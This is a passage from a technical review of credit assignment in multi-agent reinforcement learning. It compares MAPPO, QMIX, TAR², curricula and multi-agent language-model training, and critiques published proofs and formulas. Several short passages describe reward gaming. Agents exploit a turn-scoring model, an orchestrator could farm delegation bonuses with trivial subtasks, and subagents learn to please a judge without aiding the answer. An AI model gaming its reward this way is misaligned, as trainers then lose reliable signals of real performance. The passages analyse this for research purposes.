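MAPPO with its better critic input had a higher win rate than QMIX in 22 of 23 StarCraft battles and tied in the other. Its win rates averaged 97%, against 87% for QMIX. In six football exercises, MAPPO scored in 66–95% of attempts and QMIX in 3–16%. In the card game Hanabi, MAPPO scored 23.9 points and VDN 23.8 with two players, and 23.0 and 21.3 with five. The Hanabi comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition, because MAPPO's critic received each player's hidden cards in training and VDN did not.

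MAPPO's success depended on careful settings, several of which address problems that starve agents. Yu and colleagues recommend large batches, which average out noise from teammates. They also recommend reusing each batch only a few times and keeping policy updates small. They suspect this helps by limiting how quickly agents' teammates change. Splitting each batch into four parts made MAPPO fail on every map they selected for that test.

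The StarCraft gap depended heavily on tuning. Two battles account for more than half of it, and QMIX did far better in both when Hu and colleagues retested it. They used a different optimizer, estimated returns over several steps, and adjusted the exploration period and the amount of stored data. On the map with six hydralisks, exploring for longer raised QMIX's win rate by 38 percentage points. The first two columns below give Yu and colleagues' win rates. The last two give those of Hu and colleagues, who used one group of settings per method for nearly all maps.

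| Battle | MAPPO | QMIX | QMIX, retest | VDN, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 89 | 76 | 90 | 90 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 94 | 39 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88 | 9 | 84 | 87 |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 100 | 84 | 100 | 98 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 84 | 83 | 75 | 43 |

Searching equally many settings for each method can therefore still be unfair, since the search can miss the settings that matter most to one of them. In the retest, MAPPO and QMIX performed about equally well on these maps. Hu and colleagues did not repeat the football experiments, so the retest does not address those results.

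The retest also weakens the case for the more flexible methods. Over nine hard StarCraft battles and a predator-prey game, the average score was 94.9% for QMIX, 92.5% for QPLEX, 91.2% for VDN and 29.2% for LICA. Most of the gap between VDN and QMIX came from the last battle in the table. In the other eight, VDN won 96.4% of the time and QMIX 96.8%. LICA's score is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues had made its critic about 76 times smaller.

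Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX's restriction speeds up learning in these games by ruling out unhelpful solutions. When they removed the same restriction from two actor-critic methods that didn't need it, both learned less efficiently. They point out that the StarCraft reward comes largely from damage dealt, which is already close to a sum over the units. QPLEX could do better than QMIX on a task that resembles the 12 and −12 table.

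These benchmarks reveal little about starved agents, because win rates measure only the team's performance. Almost all of the agents in Yu and colleagues' tests also shared a network with their teammates, so an agent could benefit from its teammates' experience even when its own signal was poor. The results show that dividing the value is often unnecessary for a high team score, but not that MAPPO would enable a starved agent to learn if it had its own network and a specialised job.

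More recent work also gives reason not to choose a method by its StarCraft score. In a 2025 benchmarking study, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues found that many algorithms with leading results on StarCraft and football could do worse than standard ones on other cooperative tasks.

A well-tuned MAPPO team is therefore the sensible starting point when fresh episodes are easy to generate. Value decomposition has a clearer advantage when they are hard to generate, because Q-learning can reuse stored episodes many times. The stored episodes should still be fairly recent. Hu and colleagues found that QMIX learned more stably with 5,000 stored episodes than with 20,000.

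### Language models that assign the credit

Two methods from 2025 use a language model to divide credit. In QLLM, the model writes a program that combines the agents' values into a team value, replacing QMIX's mixing network. The program has no parameters to train, and QLLM also uses the language model to check candidate programs for errors. In LLM-MCA, a language model acts as the critic. It reads a record of what the agents did and splits the team reward into a number for each agent, which is used to train that agent's policy. Both papers report better results than established alternatives on standard cooperative games.

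A written program has the advantage that the trainer can read and test it. If each agent will choose the action it gives the highest value, the program must never lower the team's value when one agent's value rises. The trainer can check this by raising each agent's value slightly in many situations.

A language model that judges the agents directly is harder to check. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats such judgments as predictions until someone compares them with the results of changing an action. The record of past episodes may not contain enough information to judge from. Suppose a door is open in half of the episodes, but the record doesn't mention it. A robot always goes left when the door is open and right when it is closed, and the team always succeeds. Perhaps going left always works and going right fails when the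 door is open, which makes left better by 0.5 on average. Or perhaps going right always works and going left fails when the door is closed, which makes right better by 0.5. Both possibilities produce the same record, so no judge could tell from it which action deserves more credit.

The trainer can settle such cases by resampling actions from saved situations, as described earlier. These checks matter because a language model's predictions can be wrong, as they often were in Lu and colleagues' Minecraft test. If the credit a language model assigns often has the wrong sign in a sample of these checks, more training on it will make the agents worse.

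## Rewards that arrive late or through another agent's hidden help

Most of the benchmarks in those comparisons reward the team during the episode, for example for damage dealt in a StarCraft battle. When the only reward comes at the end, the learning algorithm has to assign credit across time and across agents at once. Five agents acting for 100 steps take 500 actions, and the algorithm has only one reward from which to estimate what each action contributed.

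One response is reward redistribution. A network learns to predict the final return from a record of the whole episode. The trainer then uses the network's predictions to split the actual return into a reward for each agent at each step, so that the rewards add up to the return.

### Three steps and two robots

Suppose two robots have three steps to deliver a shelf for a reward of 10. Robot B must back out of the aisle at step 1 so that robot A can load the right shelf at step 2 and deliver it at step 3. After a successful delivery, the network assigns 30%, 40% and 30% of the return to the three steps, then divides each step's reward between the robots.

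| | Step 1 (3 points) | Step 2 (4 points) | Step 3 (3 points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | turns on the spot: 10%, or 0.3 | loads the shelf: 90%, or 3.6 | delivers it: 90%, or 2.7 | 6.6 |
| Robot B | backs out: 90%, or 2.7 | waits: 10%, or 0.4 | waits: 10%, or 0.3 | 3.4 |

Countless other splits also add up to 10, including one that gives most of the reward to A for turning on the spot. To find a sensible split, the network has to compare episodes. Suppose B clears the aisle in half of all episodes and A loads the right shelf in half, independently, and the team earns 10 only when both happen. The best prediction that adds up separate values for the robots' actions is

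−2.5 + 5 (if B clears the aisle) + 5 (if A loads the right shelf)

This gives the two useful actions equal credit and turning on the spot none. But it predicts 7.5 for a successful episode, so the trainer has to rescale the rewards to add up to 10. With rescaling, B gets no credit for clearing the aisle if A then loads the wrong shelf, because the return is 0 and so is every share of it. The unscaled prediction would still have given B credit.

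### From AREL to TAR²

AREL, a method from 2022, uses attention, a type of network layer that learns how much weight to give each part of its input. It predicts one reward per step for the whole team, so it assigns credit to steps but not to individual agents. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by She, Gupta and Kochenderfer, splits the reward among agents as well. The paper reports better results than several alternatives on many versions of two grid games, one with a series of rooms and one with locked doors. It also shows that agents can learn different policies depending on whether each receives its own redistributed reward or all of them share the total, which matters for the guarantees claimed for later methods.

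TAR², short for temporal-agent reward redistribution, first appeared in Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The fuller account is Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*. It calculates rewards as in the robot table:

reward for agent i at step t = (agent i's weight at step t) × (weight of step t) × R

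R is the return of the whole episode. The agents' weights add up to 1 at each step, and the step weights add up to 1 over the episode. The network computes the weights from each agent's observations and actions, and from the final observations and actions, which show how the episode ended.

Training minimises

(R − sum of all predicted rewards)² + λ × (error in identifying the agents' actions)

The second term, weighted by λ, trains the network to identify which action each agent took, so that its internal representation keeps the agents' behaviour distinct. The target doesn't include the true contribution of any action, because that is unknown. The trainer turns the predictions into positive shares of the actual return, trains the agents on those shares with MAPPO, and periodically retrains the network on stored episodes.

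Accurate shares can remove a lot of noise. In the earlier 0/1 game, if k agents pick 1, the team earns k and each of those agents deserves a share of 1/k, so each gets exactly 1, whatever its teammates did.

Dividing a reward into shares doesn't remove the effect of luck, however. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, argue that methods that reweight rewards in hindsight often fail to separate skill from luck. If the same good pass leads to a goal half the time by chance, TAR² gives the passer a share of the goal's reward in only about half the episodes.

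### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Kapoor and colleagues argue that TAR² can't change which policies are best, because it is a form of potential-based reward shaping. This technique, from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, adds an extra reward each time the environment moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, each state's potential is added once and subtracted once, which cancels out. If Φ is 0 wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s) remains from state s onwards. The agent's next action can't change that amount, so adding it to the return doesn't change which action is best.

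In the cooking game described earlier, agents earned 5 points each time they picked up a worthless soup. With a potential of 5 for holding a soup and 0 otherwise, they would have lost those points when they delivered it.

The guarantee holds even if Φ is badly wrong, but a wrong Φ can slow learning. In a policy-gradient update, subtracting Φ(s) from the return has the same effect as using it as a baseline, so a poor Φ makes the updates noisier. A critic trained on the shaped rewards can learn to cancel the error, but that takes time.

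With several agents, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, including bad ones. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Agents stuck on a reward of 7 in the climbing game would therefore still be stuck after shaping.

### Why TAR² doesn't have this guarantee

In their proof, Kapoor and colleagues define agent i's potential at step t as R multiplied by the agent's total share up to that step. This potential depends on how the episode later ends and on the weights the network assigns, so it isn't a function of the state. Its final value is also the agent's full share of the return, which varies between episodes, so the extra rewards don't cancel.

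For example, suppose robot B can earn the team 10 by helping robot A or 8 by working alone. The network underestimates the value of helping.

| B's choice | Team return | B's share | B's redistributed reward | Team return plus redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help A | 10 | 10% | 1 | 11 |
| Work alone | 8 | 50% | 4 | 12 |

The proof applies to the last column, where TAR² adds its redistributed rewards to the original reward. The published training procedure uses the redistributed rewards alone. In both cases, B learns to work alone and the team loses 2, even though the robots' shares add up to the full return.

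The same example contradicts a second claim, that redistribution changes the length of each agent's average update but not its direction. If B switches to helping, the team's expected return rises by 2, but B's redistributed reward falls by 3. The proof treats B's share as a fixed multiplier, but the share varies with what B does.

Assigning a reward to the wrong time step can also starve an agent. An action's update counts only the rewards that come after it. If the network put all 10 points on step 1 of the shelf delivery, A would get no reward for loading the shelf at step 2. Placing a reward too late does less harm, since it mostly leaves the original delay in place.

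The argument also changed between versions. In 2024 the network predicted each reward directly and the weights were only implicit, so how closely the rewards matched the return depended on the network's accuracy. The fuller 2025 account added explicit normalisation. A revised version, *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025), criticises methods whose guarantees depend on a network's accuracy, a criticism that also applies to the 2024 version. It claims that a separate normalisation step preserves the best policy however inaccurate the network is. Normalisation does guarantee that the rewards add up to the return, but B's case shows that this isn't enough to preserve the best policy when each agent learns from its own share.

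A trainer who wants the guarantee can have a network estimate the final return from the current state alone, use that estimate as Φ, set Φ to 0 at the end of the episode, and keep the original reward. However, this gives every agent the same signal, much as an ordinary critic does.

### How well TAR² worked

TAR²'s results are more encouraging than its theory. In the 2024 version, Kapoor and colleagues tested it on one battle, five marines against six, in SMACLite, a lightweight imitation of the StarCraft benchmark. TAR² beat AREL and an equal division of the return over time, but not the game's own step-by-step rewards. It worked better when the reward network trained alone for the first 2,000 episodes, presumably because the network's early predictions were poor.

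The 2025 tests covered three SMACLite battles and three football exercises. Kapoor and colleagues withheld the games' usual rewards until the end of each episode, then compared ways of redistributing the total. In all six tasks, TAR² reached higher returns than equal division, AREL and STAS (which, like TAR², splits rewards over both time and agents). In football, it matched or beat the best of the original step-by-step rewards. Removing the normalisation made learning unstable, and hiding the final outcome from the network made performance much worse.

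Tuning may explain some of TAR²'s lead over STAS and AREL. Kapoor and colleagues list the agents' learning rate and entropy bonus among the settings they searched for TAR², but not among those for STAS and AREL. They also measured returns rather than wins. Resampling some of the actions given large shares of the return would show whether those actions change it.

### Starting with easier tasks

Like other ways of dividing credit, redistribution can't help a team that never succeeds. Curriculum learning instead starts the team on easier versions of the task and gradually makes them harder.

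Lin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CCL*, automate this for teams. Training starts with goals close to the agents. At each round, the method:

1. Trains the team with MAPPO on a sample of tasks and records how often it succeeds at each.
2. Scores the tasks, aiming to favour those the team solves about half the time.
3. Estimates scores for untested tasks from the most similar tested ones.
4. Creates new tasks by altering existing ones, and mixes in old ones so that the team doesn't forget them.

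When the method combines two tasks, it determines separately for each agent whether to move that agent's part. This means one agent's goal can become harder while another's stays the same, which helps when some agents learn more slowly.

The team received 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds. VACL is an earlier curriculum method.

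| Task | MAPPO without a curriculum | VACL | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a ramp | under 1 | 94.7 | 98.4 |
| Lock boxes and return | under 1 | 95.4 | 99.1 |
| Spread out over landmarks | under 1 | 90 | 99 |
| Spread out, harder version | under 1 | 91 | 95 |
| Push balls to landmarks | 2 | 90 | 96 |

Most of the gain comes from having a good curriculum at all. CCL scores 4 to 9 points higher than VACL, and on the harder spreading task the gap is smaller than VACL's variation of 6.9 points. CCL did learn faster on the easier spreading task, where it needed about 20 million training samples and every other method needed more than 50 million.

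These success rates are more informative about individual agents than a typical team score is. Lin and colleagues define success as every agent reaching its own goal state, so a team with an idle agent would fail. CCL makes success common enough for MAPPO to learn from the team reward, but it doesn't divide the credit among the agents.

Anyone reimplementing the method should check the scoring formula, which is printed as

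score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|r − 0.5|))

where r is the success rate. This is lowest, at 0.5, when the team succeeds half the time, and highest, at 0.73, when it always succeeds or always fails. That is the opposite of what Lin and colleagues intend. Removing the minus sign from the exponent gives the curve they describe, so this may be only a printing error.

### One key and two doors

An agent can also fail to learn because its useful action helps a teammate that never sees it. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call such actions hidden gifts. In their task, two agents on a small grid each have a locked door but share one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors open within 150 steps. The agent that opens its door first must drop the key for the other.

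Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. When an agent finds the key on the floor, it can't tell whether its teammate has already used the key. The agent that drops the key may not see anyone pick it up, and benefits only if its teammate has learned to find and use it.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, with ten runs each. They included MAPPO, COMA, VDN, QMIX and a plain policy-gradient method with a critic. All nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. They failed in different ways:

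- With VDN, QMIX and two related methods, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether and rarely opened even their own doors.
- MAPPO agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key.
- With independent PPO, one agent dropped the key more often as the other did so less, and then they swapped.
- COMA agents still dropped the key occasionally, but their training became unstable and they earned very little.

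Dropping the key at the wrong time may explain part of this. Suppose, for example, that half of an agent's drops come before it has opened its door and make it lose the 0.5. After the other half, its teammate opens the second door 10% of the time. Dropping the key then loses the agent 0.25 on average and gains it 0.05, so it learns to keep the key. This is much like how the weaker footballer described earlier learned not to shoot.

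Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Plain policy-gradient agents opened both doors far more often than random agents once they were told their own previous action, but MAPPO, COMA and QMIX still failed. Malenfant and Richards had reasoned that agents needed a record of dropping the key. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent with a memory could already have worked out that it had dropped the key when its "holding the key" signal switched off.

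The comparison also doesn't show that PPO itself is the problem. MAPPO used a fifth of the plain method's learning rate and reused each batch 15 times, whereas Yu and colleagues advise reusing batches sparingly.

### A correction for the shared reward

The successful agents' results still varied a lot. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the teammate's learning, which changes the value of dropping the key. They derived a correction that adds a second gradient term for the collective reward, scaled according to the teammate's policy. A simpler version, self-correction, uses the agent's own policy instead, so it needs no access to the teammate. For this version, the trainer must know which part of the reward is individual and which is collective.

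Over 26,000 episodes, policy-gradient agents reached fairly high success rates with or without a correction, but self-correction gave the steadiest results. It was also steadier than two versions of LOLA, an older method in which each agent accounts for how its teammate will learn.

The self-correction term divides the collective gradient by the log-probability of the agent's final action. Ignoring the sign, this multiplies the gradient by about 1.4 when that probability is 0.5 and by about 100 when it is 0.99. Some of the benefit may therefore come from just giving the collective reward more weight, which a trainer could test by multiplying that reward by a constant. The sign also needs checking, because the derivation equates the average log-probability, which is negative, with the policy's entropy, which is positive. When Malenfant and Richards deliberately reversed the correction, the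 agents competed for the key and opened both doors less often.

They also tried changing the rewards. An extra point for dropping the key after opening a door made the agents learn to cooperate faster. Penalising an agent for each step it kept the key after opening its door made the agents avoid the key altogether. The penalty was at least 0.5 per step, so holding the key for one step too long cancelled everything the agent had earned from its door.

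## Language-model agents that take turns

Language-model agents often act one after another, unlike warehouse robots, which all move at once. For example, a planner writes an instruction, a solver replies, and the planner reads the reply before writing the next one. GRPO still gives every message the same advantage, based on the final answer.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that turn-taking doesn't discourage passivity, even though a poor reply leaves the next agent with less to work with. The paper studied ReMA, an earlier system in which a planner and a solver discuss a maths problem. The two agents share one network and differ only in their instructions.

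In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner did the whole calculation itself, overlooked the second E and got 2,520. The solver replied with a blank message, the planner ended the discussion, and the solver submitted 2,520. A solver that counted the letters could have found the right answer, 1,260.

A blank reply from the solver does not hurt the team's result when the planner is right, so the solver has less to contribute as the planner improves. If a solver that checks the work corrects 40% of the planner's mistakes, checking adds 20 percentage points to the team's success rate when the planner is right half the time, but only 4 when it is right 90% of the time. Blank replies also give the planner more reason to do all the work itself.

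### Influence measured by masking attention

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each message in a finished discussion influenced the next one. They blocked every layer's attention to the message and compared the network's predictions for the next message with and without the block. If the predictions barely changed, the message had little influence.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the solver had much less influence than the planner. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies narrowed the gap, but the solver still had less influence than it had before training.

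The accuracy figures from this test are weaker evidence. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the untrained team scored 75.0% and the ReMA team 74.4%, a drop of three problems. The ReMA team with the extra instructions scored 75.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked each agent's influence during training. The solver's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after 20 steps, even though it trained on easier problems.

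A team whose solver does nothing should still do about as well as its planner working alone, so laziness alone can't explain a reward of zero. Something else must have failed. The answers may have been badly formatted, as every output was in the GRPO run described earlier. Logging the share of blank, badly formatted and wrong answers would show which problem came first.

Masking is a limited test for laziness because it measures influence rather than usefulness, so a confident mistake can score higher than a correct confirmation. It also captures only the effect on the next message, and hiding part of a conversation may itself make a network behave oddly. A low score is a good reason to resample the agent's messages and see whether better ones raise the team's success rate.

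### Three remedies

Zhang and colleagues call their repaired system Dr. MAMR. It makes three changes to ReMA's training:

- It no longer divides each attempt's update by the number of turns, a step they blame for rewarding short discussions.
- It adds a bonus for influence. Because one measurement is noisy, the method finds messages in other attempts that express nearly the same idea and averages their influence.
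- It lets the solver discard its earlier replies and start again, and rewards restarts that seem to have helped.

The trainer also uses masking to compute the restart reward. After the discussion ends, it hides everything the solver wrote before the restart and checks whether the final answer becomes more or less likely. The restart receives a reward of +1 if hiding this text makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong answer less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases.

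Anyone reimplementing the influence bonus should check its sign, because the printed formula would penalise influential messages, which Zhang and colleagues clearly intend to reward. The formula takes the log-probability of the next message with the earlier message hidden and subtracts its log-probability with the earlier message visible. If a solver's reply raises the probability of the planner's next message from 0.2 to 0.6, the result is log 0.2 − log 0.6, or about −1.1, which the method then adds to the advantage.

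The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The untrained team uses the same two roles as ReMA.

| Model size | Single agent, GRPO | Untrained team | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.70 | 30.63 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7B | 55.08 | 50.24 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14B | 58.05 | 55.41 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

ReMA improved on the untrained team at every size but never matched a single agent. Dr. MAMR beat both ReMA and the single agent. At 7B, its average lead over the single agent is 3.4 points across seven benchmarks, but almost half of that lead comes from two small benchmarks, where it solved one more problem out of 30 and three more out of 40. On the other five, the average lead is 2.5 points.

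Dr. MAMR's base model rarely restarted without prompting, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on examples in which GPT-4o, a stronger model, had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart. Some of Dr. MAMR's gain may come from those examples. Zhang and colleagues note that a similar first stage made little difference to ReMA, but ReMA's examples did not teach restarting.

They also removed each remedy in turn from the 7B version:

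| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| Keeps division by turns | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| No influence bonus | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| No restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |

All the differences favour the full version, but some are tiny. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the first two gaps in that column amount to two problems each and the third to one. AMC23 has 40 problems, and its gaps amount to three, four and two. The larger gaps on OlympiadBench are better evidence for the first two remedies. Restarts made the least difference on all four benchmarks.

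Dr. MAMR kept both agents' influence rising throughout training. The method rewards influence directly, so the rise shows that the bonus worked, but not that the agents were helping each other more. The accuracy scores are a better test of that.

### Does dividing by the number of turns make agents lazy?

ReMA averages its update over the turns in an attempt, so each turn in a two-turn discussion counts twice as much as each turn in a four-turn one. Zhang and colleagues argue that this favours short discussions, and therefore lazy ones. They prove that if two attempts begin the same way and earn the same reward, the shorter one produces the larger update unless the longer one's gradient at a given turn is larger by a factor of at least the ratio of the turn counts.

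This is correct, but a larger update is an advantage only when the attempt succeeds. Suppose half the attempts in a group succeed, so successes have an advantage of +1 and failures −1:

| Attempt | Turns | Advantage | Weight on each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short success | 2 | +1 | +0.50 |
| Long success | 4 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Short failure | 2 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Long failure | 4 | −1 | −0.25 |

The November 2025 version of the paper says that when both attempts fail, the shorter one "is penalized less", but the theorem implies the opposite, as the last two rows show. The same passage cites earlier work that found dividing by the number of words favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Dividing by the number of turns should have the same effects.

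In this table, the weights of the short attempts add up to zero, as do those of the long attempts, so lazy discussions that succeed as often as thorough ones are neither reinforced nor discouraged overall.

A little algebra extends this to unequal success rates. Suppose a fraction q of attempts are short and succeed at rate s, and the rest are long and succeed at rate l. Measured from the group's mean, the average advantage is (1 − q)(s − l) for short attempts and −q(s − l) for long ones. Dividing these by the numbers of turns, T_S and T_L, gives

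net push towards short attempts ∝ (s − l) × [(1 − q)/T_S + q/T_L]

The bracket is always positive, so the push has the same sign as s − l. If thorough discussions succeed more often, training favours them regardless of the turn counts. With only two kinds of attempt, dividing by turns changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

The bias can appear when there are more than two kinds of attempt. Suppose lazy two-turn attempts succeed 60% of the time, thorough four-turn attempts 65%, and confused attempts 25%, and all three are equally common. The mean success rate is then 50%. Dividing each kind's difference from the mean by its number of turns gives lazy attempts an average push of 0.10/2 = 0.05 and thorough ones 0.15/4 = 0.0375, so lazy attempts are reinforced more even though they succeed less often. If both kinds were below the mean, the division would penalise lazy attempts more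 heavily.

Zhang and colleagues found that attempts with lazy replies had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps. That fits their account, but the bias also requires those attempts to score above their group's average, and they don't report whether they did. Accuracy fell when they kept the division, but that doesn't establish the cause either, because removing the division multiplies the total weight of a four-turn attempt by four, which may have acted partly like a higher learning rate.

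A trainer can test this by grouping attempts by length and adding up the weighted advantages for each length. If the short, lazy attempts get a larger positive total than longer attempts that succeed more often, the division is harmful.

### An experiment with scores for every turn

Another possible remedy is to have a trained model score each turn, so that a blank reply no longer gets the same signal as a useful one. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with ReMA, training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to agents exploiting the scoring model.

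Their formula suggests another explanation for the collapse. GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a message's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding a success once that ratio passes a limit, typically 1.2. The printed formula adds the turn's score to this ratio instead of to the reward. A ratio of 1 plus a score of 0.5 gives 1.5, which exceeds the limit, so a successful turn produces no update. The limit doesn't stop updates from failures in the same way. If the code matches the formula, the model learned almost entirely by making its failed messages less likely, which could cause a collapse without any exploitation. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against scoring individual turns.

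### Kimi K2.5: train the orchestrator and freeze the rest

Larger systems often replace the fixed planner and solver with an orchestrator. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an orchestrator as an agent that plans the task, creates subagents while the task is running, gives each a role, a model, tools and instructions, and combines their results. The subagents can work in parallel. If four of five subagents return good evidence but the fifth misleads the orchestrator into a wrong answer, a shared reward penalises all five.

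Moonshot AI avoided this problem in Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, by training only the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints from earlier in the model's training, and the orchestrator treats their outputs like results from any other tool. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives two reasons for this choice, ambiguous credit and unstable training. Credit is ambiguous because some subagents may do badly when the final answer is correct, or well when it is wrong.

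Freezing the subagents breaks the feedback loop described earlier, but their answers still vary by chance, so the orchestrator needs enough attempts to average out that variation. To save computation, Moonshot trained the orchestrator with small subagents first, then with larger ones.

The orchestrator can become passive in its own way by doing all the work itself, which *Kimi K2.5* calls serial collapse. Like the weaker footballer described earlier, it may stop delegating before it has learned to do it well. Moonshot therefore added two temporary rewards:

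reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first term encourages the orchestrator to try parallel work. On its own, it would also reward creating subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. The orchestrator could still exploit both terms, for example by creating many trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the result counted. *Kimi K2.5* does not give the schedule. A trainer who copies the method should keep measuring delegation after both terms reach zero, because any that disappears then was probably happening only for the bonus.

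Moonshot also limited the length of attempts in critical steps instead of total steps. The critical steps in a stage are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the team takes 53 steps in total. Adding five short subtasks would leave the count at 31, while splitting the longest task into two parallel halves of 15 steps would reduce it to 16. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes this measure as a form of credit for the orchestrator, since it distinguishes useful parallel work from padding.

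During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. On broad search tasks, the finished system scored 79.0% on a measure of how accurately and completely it found the requested items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and it was up to 4.5 times faster. According to Kimi's announcement, the system can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. These results support training an orchestrator, but they don't show whether freezing the subagents was better than training them, because the comparison was with a single agent.

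### What freezing gives up

A frozen subagent can't learn to search better, write clearer reports or follow the kind of instructions its orchestrator has learned to write. The orchestrator may also learn to work around weaknesses that later subagents won't have.

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*. Their system had a main agent that planned and a subagent that searched the web, each with its own copy of a 30-billion-parameter model. In separate runs, they trained both agents, only the main agent, and a single agent with the subagent's tools. Training both gave the highest reward, followed by training only the main agent and then the single agent. Training both also beat training only the main agent on three web-research benchmarks throughout the runs.

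Their method, M-GRPO, gives each agent its own reward and baseline. The main agent's reward depends on the format and correctness of the final answer. For the subagent,

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × (main agent's answer is correct) + 0.5 × (a language model's rating of the subtask)

A subagent that does its subtask perfectly gets a reward of 0.6 even if the main agent answers wrongly, while one that does its subtask badly gets 0.5 if the team succeeds. If the reward depended only on the team's result, the bad work would get more. Hong and colleagues call the balance between the last two weights crucial, since too much weight on the final answer adds noise and too much on the rating rewards work that doesn't help the team. They did not report results for other weights.

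The subagent's baseline is its average reward over all its calls for the same question. This is like the separate baselines in Dr. MAS, but the calls may be for very different subtasks. So an easy lookup tends to get a positive advantage and a difficult one a negative advantage, even if the subagent handled both well.

M-GRPO is also relevant to the argument about turns because, on average, it weights calls as dividing by their number would. The main agent calls the subagent a different number of times in each attempt, but the training software needs batches of a fixed size, so Hong and colleagues randomly duplicated or dropped calls until every attempt had eight. Each call in a two-call attempt therefore appears four times on average, while each call in an eight-call attempt appears once. Even so, training both agents worked better than freezing one. The subagent's separate rating may have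 protected it, since a lazy reply would presumably have received a low rating.

### Crediting subagents for their reports

Later evidence complicates the case against freezing. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained a model with 124 billion parameters to research difficult questions with subagents. They trained it first by imitation, then compared three kinds of reinforcement learning from that checkpoint, using the same data. The table gives results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. A language-model judge labelled the reports. Critical steps have much the same definition as Moonshot's.

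| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.50% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Then main agent only, subagents frozen | 70.39% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Then both, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Then both, report-based credit | 73.49% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Only report-based credit improved on imitation. Freezing the subagents lowered accuracy, and so did training them with shared credit, which also made helpful reports less common. The effects of shared credit are what one would expect if the subagents were learning from results they had little control over.

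Wu and colleagues identify another problem with freezing the subagents. When one model plays both roles, training updates the orchestrator while the subagents it trains with stay on an old checkpoint. If the updated model then fills both roles in deployment, the orchestrator works with subagents it never trained with. Their method, LEAD-RL, trains both roles together so that training matches deployment.

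In LEAD-RL, the judge labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful. It sees the question, the correct answer, the subagent's instructions, its report and the evidence it found, but not the main agent's answer. The labels decide which part of the team's advantage reaches the subagent:

| Report | Team did better than average | Team did worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Keeps the positive advantage | 0 |
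| Neutral | Keeps the positive advantage | Keeps the negative advantage |
| Harmful | 0 | Keeps the negative advantage |

The trainer treats a label as neutral if the judge's confidence is below 0.8. It also divides the credit among the subagents whose advantage isn't zero, so that creating more subagents doesn't automatically make the update larger.

In practice, this both filters credit and adds a reward for good reports, although Wu and colleagues describe it only as filtering. Suppose the team's advantage is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, whatever a subagent writes. A neutral report then receives an average credit of 0, a helpful one +0.5 and a harmful one −0.5. Subagents therefore learn to write reports the judge rates as helpful, even when the reports have no effect on the answer. This may be desirable, since it gives a useful signal to a subagent whose orchestrator ignores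 good evidence. But a mistaken or easily fooled judge can bias training.

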